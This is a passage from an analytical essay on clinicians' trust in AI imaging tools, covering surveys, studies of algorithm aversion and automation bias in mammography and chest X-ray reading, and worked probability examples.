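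The sample is also small, and its 18 participants were volunteers who already had experience with AI. Even in a random sample of 18 radiologists, 11 mentions would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 36% to 83%.

Time saved has the highest count, but the radiologists linked it to whether they would use a tool rather than whether they would believe it. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate program if it slowed them down a lot, while three said they would give up some time if patients benefited.

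Seventeen radiologists named accuracy and 11 named evidence of performance, so at least six cared about accuracy but didn't mention studies as a way to assess it. They may have taken studies for granted or expect to judge a tool by using it.

### Other readers, and doctors who see only the report

Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, surveyed 17 radiologists in one department in Singapore. Thirteen were still in training, and all had read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Their average confidence was 9.3 out of 10 for software tested on local data, but 5.8 for software backed by the vendor's own analyses. That ranking is sensible, because some models perform badly at hospitals whose data they weren't trained on.

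However, AI whose use followed national guidelines scored 8.8, almost as much as locally tested software, although a guideline doesn't show how a product performs on one hospital's patients. The survey also relied on what radiologists said about different kinds of evidence and did not check whether they would follow a locally tested program more readily than an untested one.

In a 2024 survey of Swedish breast radiologists, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 said they would trust AI assessments of screening exams to a high or fairly high degree, and 18 were uncertain. Their comments suggest why so many hesitated, and they describe conditions that a single trust score doesn't capture. One would trust the software on easy cases but much less when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. Another thought that only a few systems were good enough. Some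 wanted proof that a system had been tested thoroughly with their own site's mammography equipment.

*Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) found that 54% of respondents thought junior colleagues trust AI more than experienced readers do, while 21% thought the opposite. But only 57 people replied to about 5,000 emails, and nearly four in five of them had more than ten years' experience, so the result is mostly senior radiologists' opinion of their juniors.

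Radiographers, the staff who take the images, provide some direct evidence on this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers rated their trust in AI from 0 to 5. Students began at an average of 4.1 and radiographers at 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once they were working with the AI, the averages fell to 3.5 and 3.0. So the senior radiologists may well be right, but the difference was modest.

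Physicians who order scans are in a different position from radiologists because they see the report but usually not the software's output. In *Implementation of AI in radiology*, Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues (2025) asked 169 surgeons, internists and general practitioners in Germany what would make them trust AI. The most common answer was transparency (56.3%), meaning an explanation of how the system works and full disclosure of its training data, followed by clear rules on liability (25%) and data protection audits (11.7%).

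The referring physicians chose from predefined answers, and Gotta and colleagues don't report accuracy among them, so this result doesn't show that the physicians value transparency above accuracy. The researchers also didn't ask how much experience the physicians had with AI.

Still, it is reasonable to want openness from a system that you can't check. A radiologist can compare the software's mark with the image, but a general practitioner who reads "no fracture" can't tell whether software contributed to that conclusion. Referring physicians do have the advantage of often finding out what happened next. A surgeon who operates for appendicitis and finds a healthy appendix knows that the scan report was wrong. But unless the report states what the software contributed, she doesn't know whether to lower her trust in the software or in the radiologist.

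### What each signal says about the next patient

The best basis for trust would help a radiologist predict whether the tool is right about a particular patient. Published evidence comes closest because it gives a measured error rate, which is the right starting estimate if the study's patients and scanners resemble her own.

But a published rate is an average. In a hypothetical trial, a tool finds 79 of 80 cancers that are easy to see and 16 of 20 that lie in dense breast tissue. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, but a radiologist reading the mammogram of a woman with dense breasts needs the figure for that group, which is 80%. The Swedish radiologist who trusted AI mainly on easy cases was making the same distinction.

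Reputation is a much weaker guide. A university may have less reason than a company to exaggerate, and radiologists are right to be wary when vendors fund or help to write so many of the studies. But models trained at famous institutions can fail elsewhere too. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognise the hospital were trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich were also reassured when reputable hospitals had adopted a tool, though the spread of CAD shows that wide adoption is no guide to quality.

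A colleague's opinion of a tool is only as reliable as the experience behind it. If ten radiologists each counted a tool's hits and misses, their pooled counts would be useful data. Colleagues in a department usually share impressions instead, such as "it's good on lung nodules". If nine people got that impression from one enthusiast, their agreement still reflects only one radiologist's experience.

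How well a tool fits the workflow is a very poor guide to its accuracy, since a wrong result can appear on the screen as quickly as a right one. But a tool that slows radiologists down may have poor specificity, because false alarms take time to check. In Singapore, only 7 of the 17 radiologists agreed that AI reduced their workload, and the others blamed the time spent on cases where they and the software disagreed. One interviewee felt obliged to investigate further whenever the AI flagged a mammogram that she or he had thought normal. A tool can also be slow because it needs too many clicks, and a radiologist who stops using it for that reason may be abandoning an accurate tool.

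### The limits of learning from experience

Radiologists' direct experience with a tool reveals its common errors well but is a poor way to learn about rare ones. It still looks like the most trustworthy source because it comes from their own patients and scanners. In the focus groups that Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, radiologists wanted scientific validation and an independent assessor, but they also wanted to try a tool themselves on thousands of mammograms.

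If a radiologist sees 100 cancers a year, far more than most screening radiologists do, a tool with 95% sensitivity will miss about five of them and a tool with 90% sensitivity about ten. These numbers vary by chance from year to year. The better tool will miss eight or more in about one year in eight, and the worse tool will miss seven or fewer in about one year in five. Even a radiologist who knew about every miss could therefore mistake one tool for the other.

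A radiologist won't know about every cancer the software misses. If it leaves five unmarked and she can find four of them on her own, she will notice those four misses. Neither she nor the software finds the fifth. That miss does the most harm, and she hears about it only if the patient is diagnosed later and someone reviews the old images and tells the radiologist.

A more typical screening radiologist sees about 10 cancers a year. The chance that a tool with 90% sensitivity finds all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so roughly a third of such radiologists would not see the tool miss a cancer that year. If a tool has found all of the *n* cancers a radiologist has seen, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After three years and 30 cancers without a miss, the tool could still be missing one cancer in ten, and the hospital may well have installed a new version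 by then.

The test that the Serbian radiologists had in mind has the same weakness, because even 5,000 ordinary screening mammograms contain only around 25 cancers.

Since false alarms are easier to notice than misses, they can push trust in the wrong direction. Compare two tools over a year of 2,000 mammograms with 10 cancers:

| | False alarms | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A: 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | about 100 | 0.5 |
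| Tool B: 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | about 20 | 3 |

Tool A gives its user a false alarm about twice a week, and Tool B less than twice a month. Many radiologists would come to trust B more, although it misses six times as many cancers. The complaints that Goh and colleagues quote fit this pattern. Radiologists describe marks with no matching abnormality in the other view, and scars from surgery or radiation that the software flags as cancer.

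Some clinicians seem aware that an AI tool's result is harder to judge when it marks nothing on the image. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports that 54 of 56 surveyed users of a fracture-detection tool felt more confident when it found a fracture, but only 32 did when it found none.

The difficulty also arises outside imaging. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a study of British general practitioners, found that they often changed their estimate of a patient's cancer risk after seeing an algorithm's. It also notes that GPs see few patients who might have cancer and get little feedback on who turned out to have it, so they would have trouble learning whether they were right to rely on the algorithm.

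Rainey and colleagues suggest showing users cases that the AI gets wrong. A radiologist could then see more of a tool's misses in an afternoon than she would in years of screening. She would learn what its errors look like, but not how often they happen, because the trainer chose the mix of cases. She would still need figures from a proper test to know the error rate.

### When the software makes an obvious mistake

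Rare errors have little effect on trust until people see one, and then they may react too strongly. In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether a statistical algorithm's or a human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

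*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a forensic science paper, summarises experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. As a result, they preferred human forecasters, even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

Some loss of trust after a mistake is rational, and we can estimate how much. A radiologist might think there is a 90% chance that a new tool is good, with 95% sensitivity, and a 10% chance that it is poor, with 80% sensitivity. On average, she expects it to find 93.5% of cancers. Then it misses one that she can plainly see. A poor tool is four times as likely as a good one to miss any given cancer, so the chance that this one is poor rises from 10% to 31%, and her expected sensitivity should fall to about 90%. If the tool finds the next ten cancers, the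 chance that it is poor drops to about 7%, and her trust should be slightly higher than when she started. One miss therefore justifies some extra caution, but not switching the tool off. In screening, though, a radiologist takes a year to encounter ten more cancers, and if she has stopped looking at the tool's output, she will not see it find them.

Radiologists also have a fair reason to judge software more harshly than a colleague for the same error. A colleague who overlooks an obvious fracture at the end of a night shift would probably see it the next morning, but most imaging software will make the same mistake on the same image every time, and perhaps on every similar image. If it does repeat the error on similar images, radiologists are justified in trusting it much less for that type of case.

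### Whether this happens to radiologists

To demonstrate algorithm aversion in radiologists, researchers would have to show some of them a mistake made by software and others the same mistake made by a colleague, then measure how much trust fell in each group. The closest imaging studies don't make this comparison.

Rainey and colleagues come closest to measuring the fall in trust directly. Their AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. Each participant saw three examinations, chosen at random, so about five in six would have seen at least one error. Average trust fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

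Nobody told the participants the right answers, so they must have been reacting to their own disagreements with the AI or to something else about it. The study had no comparison group with an accurate AI, so part of the fall in trust may be disappointment after high expectations, which any real product might have caused. Sixteen of the 94 participants also gave no final rating.

Whether this counts as aversion depends on the definition. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term for any dislike of algorithms, while others reserve it for rejecting an algorithm that recognizably performs better than the alternative. Under the stricter definition, doubting an AI that is wrong 43% of the time is good judgement rather than aversion.

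*Beyond Algorithm Performance* (Obuchowicz, Minkowski and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, surveyed 142 physicians who use AI-assisted radiography and found lower average trust among those who had reported errors by the AI (2.37 against 2.91). It questioned each physician only once, so the errors may have reduced trust, or physicians who already distrusted the software may have looked harder for errors. The averages imply that about 70% of the physicians had reported an error.

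The clearest sign of a double standard comes from a Danish hospital. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the introduction there of software that assesses osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The software had passed an external validation, but a local expert judged that it misclassified its first patient. The team then asked the radiology department's employees what error rate they would accept. The average was 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for people. If people made errors in 10% of cases and the software in 8%, staff with these standards would accept the people and reject the software, which would mean 20 more errors per 1,000 patients. But staff might not apply their stated limits in practice, and without a survey from before the software's mistake, we can't tell whether it made them stricter.

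Studies of other health professionals give mixed results. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that pharmacists' trust dropped when a pill-recognition system rejected a correctly filled bottle, though one pharmacist said they minded this less than approval of an incorrectly filled one. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment, mostly with nurses, in which trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. The paper suggests algorithm aversion among experienced examiners as a possible cause, but they may just have been confident in their own judgement.

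One reason for the thin evidence is that researchers mostly ask people about trust and seldom check whether it is deserved. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports and only six measured calibration. The reviewers write that trust can collapse after errors even when a system performs within expected bounds, but they cite just two studies for this, one of them a simulation of intensive care. It is plausible that radiologists overreact to visible software errors, but these studies have not established that they do.

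Radiologists may also be less prone to algorithm aversion than the people in the forecasting experiments, who had to choose between the algorithm and a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Radiologists who use AI as an aid can always overrule it, so one bad result won't necessarily put them off the tool. They have no such control over scans that software clears on its own, as in the case allocation that Rajpurkar and Topol favour. If one of those scans turns out to show a cancer, radiologists can't correct the result before it reaches the patient, and they may well ask to read all of the scans themselves again.

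## Whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong

Anyone who wants hospitals to use AI early is counting on radiologists to catch its mistakes. Rajpurkar and Topol doubt that radiologists can do this, so they would give doctors and software separate jobs. The question also matters to people who want trials first, because a trial tests the doctor and the software together, and its result depends partly on how often the doctor accepts the software's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own reading of the evidence.

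### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In a British trial, CAD's marks made no significant difference to how well 50 readers interpreted mammograms. But CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases chosen to include many more CAD errors. Of the 30 cancers in the set, CAD had marked the right place in 10, only the wrong place in 11, and nothing in 9.

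Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the CAD marks in front of them and recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not expected such a low figure and wondered whether the cancers were just very hard to see. They showed the same films to 19 other readers without the marks, and those readers recalled 68%. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
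|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where CAD marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no CAD mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The biggest gap, 25 percentage points, was on the unmarked cancers. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the readers. The CAD group is unlikely to have been less skilled, since it had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19). But it also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so its readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered their recall rate by 9 points for every type of cancer, the missing marks would account for the other 16 points.

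Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers probably could not be detected on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. They may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or they may see something odd, hesitate, and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the sets that these readers had seen during the trial, a third of the cases were cancers, but only about one unmarked case in seven was. The readers had sensibly learned to find a missing mark reassuring, but they kept doing so in the new set, where one unmarked case in three was a cancer.

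CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, about twice the share in the trial, but few of the readers seem to have realised this. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful because fewer were distracting.

### Advice that was wrong on purpose

Newer software often suggests a rating for the whole mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

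| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily influenced when the suggested category was too high. The very experienced group had only five people, so the size of the advantage from experience is very uncertain.

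The experiment had no readings without AI, so the gap between the last two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. These figures are often quoted as the harm alone. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 65% without AI, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

The radiologists also disagreed with about one in five of the right suggestions. Since the AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The percentages imply that the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. So most of them did worse than they would have by copying every suggestion, even though they followed so many wrong ones.

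Doctors may be misled as easily by a colleague as by AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

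Wrong advice made performance much worse, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it as much as the supposed human advice, so their attitude to AI was a poor predictor of whether they would follow it. They also rated inaccurate advice well below accurate advice, and both groups were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. Many of them therefore sensed a problem but still didn't reject the advice.

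Gaube and colleagues gave each radiologist only two cases with wrong advice, too few to support their conclusion that some doctors are particularly susceptible to it. They found that 28% of radiologists got both cases wrong and another 28% got both right. If all radiologists were identical and had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would still get both wrong and 25% would get both right. A hospital that used a test this short to identify susceptible radiologists would therefore mostly select people who had been unlucky.

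### Ten mammogram readers and an eye tracker

The most direct recent evidence comes from a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an abstract of the same work, describes how 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the mammograms first without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

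The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It had found 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14, and it had raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women. These were the median results on the cases where the software was wrong:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy women with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

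Reading alone, a typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers the software missed, but only five or six when using it, which looks like strong evidence of over-reliance. However, a typical reader also correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy women the software falsely flagged, five or six with AI compared with three without it. Readers who believed the marks would have recalled more of these women.

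In one case from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly recalled the woman without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers about something that had worried them before.

The order of the rounds is another possible explanation, because every reader did the round without AI first. If readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, they would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, as both rows of the table show. Remembering some of the cases would probably have helped them, but practice or boredom could have changed how they read. Baltay and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of students by randomising the order of the sessions. I still expect the software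 caused much of the 32-point fall, but the design cannot show how much.

The eye tracking only modestly supports the idea that readers stopped looking. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 13 pauses instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to this reduced search. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers with AI as without it, unless the lost pause was often the one on the tumour. Readers may have seen many of these cancers and judged them harmless, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of the CAD readers.

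Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' abstract reports this for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie's article reports it for the missed cancers. Correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

An earlier eye-tracking study had a better result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that their AUC was 4% higher with AI, with no change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Concentrating on the marked areas is efficient when the marks are right, but it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

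### Giving the AI too little weight

The Rajpurkar group's experiment with 227 radiologists points to the opposite failing. Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues published it as a working paper in 2023. They explained the AI's lack of benefit on average by two mistakes in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises these mistakes as giving the AI's prediction too little weight and ignoring the statistical dependence between its evidence and the radiologists' own.

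To see what these mistakes do, it helps to work in odds. A 20% chance of disease means odds of 1 to 4. When the AI gives a result, a radiologist should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives that result in diseased patients than in healthy ones:

new odds = her odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a tool flags 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the tool then flags the X-ray, multiplying her odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, or a 69% chance.

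That calculation is correct only if the tool's mistakes are independent of hers. But both judgments are based on the same image, and the faint shadow that worried her may also have triggered the flag. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, the tool flags 90% of those with the disease and 30% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the chance of disease is only 43%. She has counted some of the evidence twice by treating the flag as an independent second opinion.

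Now suppose that she also gives the AI half the weight it seems to deserve, which means using the square root of the likelihood ratio. This gives three sets of answers:

| | AI flags the X-ray | AI does not flag the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chance of disease | 43% | 3.4% |
| Treating the AI as independent, with full weight | 69% | 2.7% |
| Treating the AI as independent, with half weight | 43% | 7.7% |

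When the tool flags the X-ray, her two mistakes happen to cancel out and she reaches the correct figure. When the tool doesn't flag it, she stays too worried. If she orders a CT scan for anyone with more than a 5% chance of disease, this patient will have a needless scan. The half weight is invented, but the example shows why telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not be enough. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight but wrongly thought it was independent would overreact to every flag.

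### Why experience did not predict who benefits

If hospitals knew which radiologists AI helps, they could give it only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, tried to identify the radiologists AI helps. They had 140 radiologists estimate the chance of 15 abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without AI, and measured how far each estimate was from the correct probability on a scale from 0 to 100.

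AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. The largest improvement was about 1.4 points and the largest decline about 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When the researchers combined all three in a model, the group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09.

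Many people would also expect AI to help weaker radiologists most, and older evidence from CAD supports this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from healthy cases and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

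Yu and colleagues found no reliable pattern of this kind, and they show how easily one can appear by chance. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, but one has a bad run of X-rays without AI. She will probably do better on the next reading with or without AI, so if she uses it, AI will seem to have helped a weak radiologist. This effect is called regression to the mean. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more from AI when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used different X-rays for each.

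The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered far more. More accurate predictions helped radiologists more, and inaccurate ones made their performance worse.

This could be consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, because the two studies measured different things. An experienced radiologist who changes her mind less often will lose less when the AI is wrong but may also gain less when it is right, so her overall benefit could be the same as a beginner's. Experience may still be valuable when the software fails.

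### How doctors can trust AI too much and too little

Both sets of findings can be true, because Alberdi, Dratsch and Taib looked at what happens when the software is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at how much weight radiologists give it across all cases. A radiologist who gives AI half the weight she should will still move towards its answer, and will do worse than she would alone whenever that answer is wrong.

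Even perfect use of AI leads to some of these errors. Suppose a radiologist judges that each of 1,000 patients has a 30% chance of disease. A tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would leave 645 unflagged, of whom 15 (2.3%) would have the disease. She could reasonably decide to send all 645 home. An experiment that showed her only those 15 would record that she wrongly followed the AI every time, although she had used it well. To establish over-reliance, researchers have to show that doctors give the AI more weight than its accuracy justifies, and most of these experiments were not designed to do that.

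The type of error also matters. When software marks a healthy area, the radiologist can examine that area herself, but when it misses a cancer, she has no particular area to check. This fits what Taib and colleagues found, but the pattern doesn't always hold. *The message matters*, a study of how to word CAD results, cites several experiments in which wrong marks increased false alarms. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also followed suggestions that were too high.

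Doctors are most likely to defer to the AI when they are unsure. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. Of the 416 readings that they first called positive and rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, they changed 161 (39%) to negative with AI. About a third of those changes were wrong, because the woman had cancer. They changed only one of the readings that they had rated 5, meaning definitely malignant. This also helps explain why experiments that ask for a yes or no can show such large effects, since a small influence is enough to reverse a borderline decision but hardly changes an estimated probability.

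When doctors see the AI's advice probably matters too. In the experiments by Dratsch and Gaube, participants saw the advice before committing to an answer. In PRAIM, alerts came only after a first reading, and radiologists dismissed nearly three-quarters of them. Many of those dismissals were correct, so PRAIM can't show that forming an opinion first makes people less willing to change their minds, but the contrast is consistent with that. NICE advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, as does Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*.

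That advice may lead doctors to miss more cancers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks that appeared automatically with marks that people had to ask for. People who had to ask raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%) but missed more cancers (32% against 26%). A hospital that delays or hides the software's output might therefore protect patients from the software's mistakes but lose some of its help. Gommers and her colleagues are running further reader studies on when to show the AI's output, according to RSNA.

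### Ten seconds on the clock

Time pressure seems likely to make over-reliance worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by asking 28 experts in pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and, two weeks later, with a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

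The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), someone who had been right alone followed the AI and got it wrong. In 29, someone who had been wrong alone got it right with the AI.

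The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But people often change their minds between two readings of the same image, so some of the 38 might have switched without the AI.

There were 19 of these switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting answers were further from the truth with the countdown, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people moved further towards the AI's answer with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

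Time pressure made experts rely somewhat more on the AI, but they didn't defer to it completely. Rosbach and colleagues also observed that the pathologists were reluctant to change their judgments when the AI contradicted them, whether or not it was right. Working against a countdown is quite different from working through a long worklist at the end of a night shift, and a whole day's fatigue could have a larger effect.

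### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these experiments shows how often AI misleads doctors in practice. Researchers include many cancers and AI errors in their test sets because they would otherwise need tens of thousands of readings to detect any effect. In the study by Taib and colleagues, two-thirds of the women had cancer and the software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases.

A set with so many cancers changes how people read, as it probably did in the early tests of CAD. The mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used came from a Swedish screening programme, so the researchers knew how radiologists had judged the same images in real life:

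| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the laboratory, half of the women had cancer. The researchers think that the radiologists gradually realised cancer was common and became much more willing to recall women. The laboratory study also used different radiologists from the original ones, and they had no earlier images to compare. Still, they recalled a third of the healthy women, which is very different from how radiologists behave in a screening clinic.

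With AI, the laboratory readers moved back towards the level of caution normal in screening. The researchers had set the software to recall about as many healthy women as an ordinary screening radiologist does. The shift caused a net loss of 23 cancers out of 379 but spared 71 healthy women a recall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in caution from following the AI's individual mistakes. A screening programme might want the shift, for example to make overcautious radiologists more like their colleagues. The rise in specificity that Taib and colleagues found may partly reflect the same effect, because both studies used Lunit's software and had readers work without AI first.

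To estimate the harm in practice, a hospital needs to know both how often the software is wrong and how often readers follow its wrong results. Suppose that 600 of 100,000 women have cancer, and that readers find 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI misses, as in Taib's study, and 5 points more of the cancers that it marks (an invented figure). If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers lose about 19 of those 60 and gain 27 of the other 540, so more women benefit than are harmed. If it misses 20%, readers with the same bias lose 38 and gain 24, so more women are harmed than benefit.

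The 32-point difference may not hold in a clinic, where radiologists may be more careful with real patients and can consult earlier scans. But a tool that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She therefore recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases. The CAD readers' questionnaires suggest that her concern is justified.

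Radiologists using AI found more cancers overall in MASAI and PRAIM, so in those programmes any loss from over-reliance must have been smaller than the gain from the AI's correct results. Neither study shows how large the loss was.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used records from ordinary practice at a large US health system to study how 389 radiologists read 117,063 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Most scans show no clot, so the higher agreement on negative results doesn't prove that the radiologists trusted those results more.

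Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that these results were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. After five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. The two groups can't both have been using the tool well unless their patients were very different.

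Later scans do little to settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or the clot might have gone by then. To find out which, someone who had seen neither the AI's result nor the radiologist's report would have to read the original scan.

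## Whether explanations and confidence scores prevent over-reliance

Many developers try to reduce over-reliance by giving doctors more than an answer. The software may highlight the part of the image that most influenced its answer, show a similar past case, display a confidence score, or include a written explanation. Developers hope that a radiologist who can see the basis for an answer will notice when the answer is wrong.

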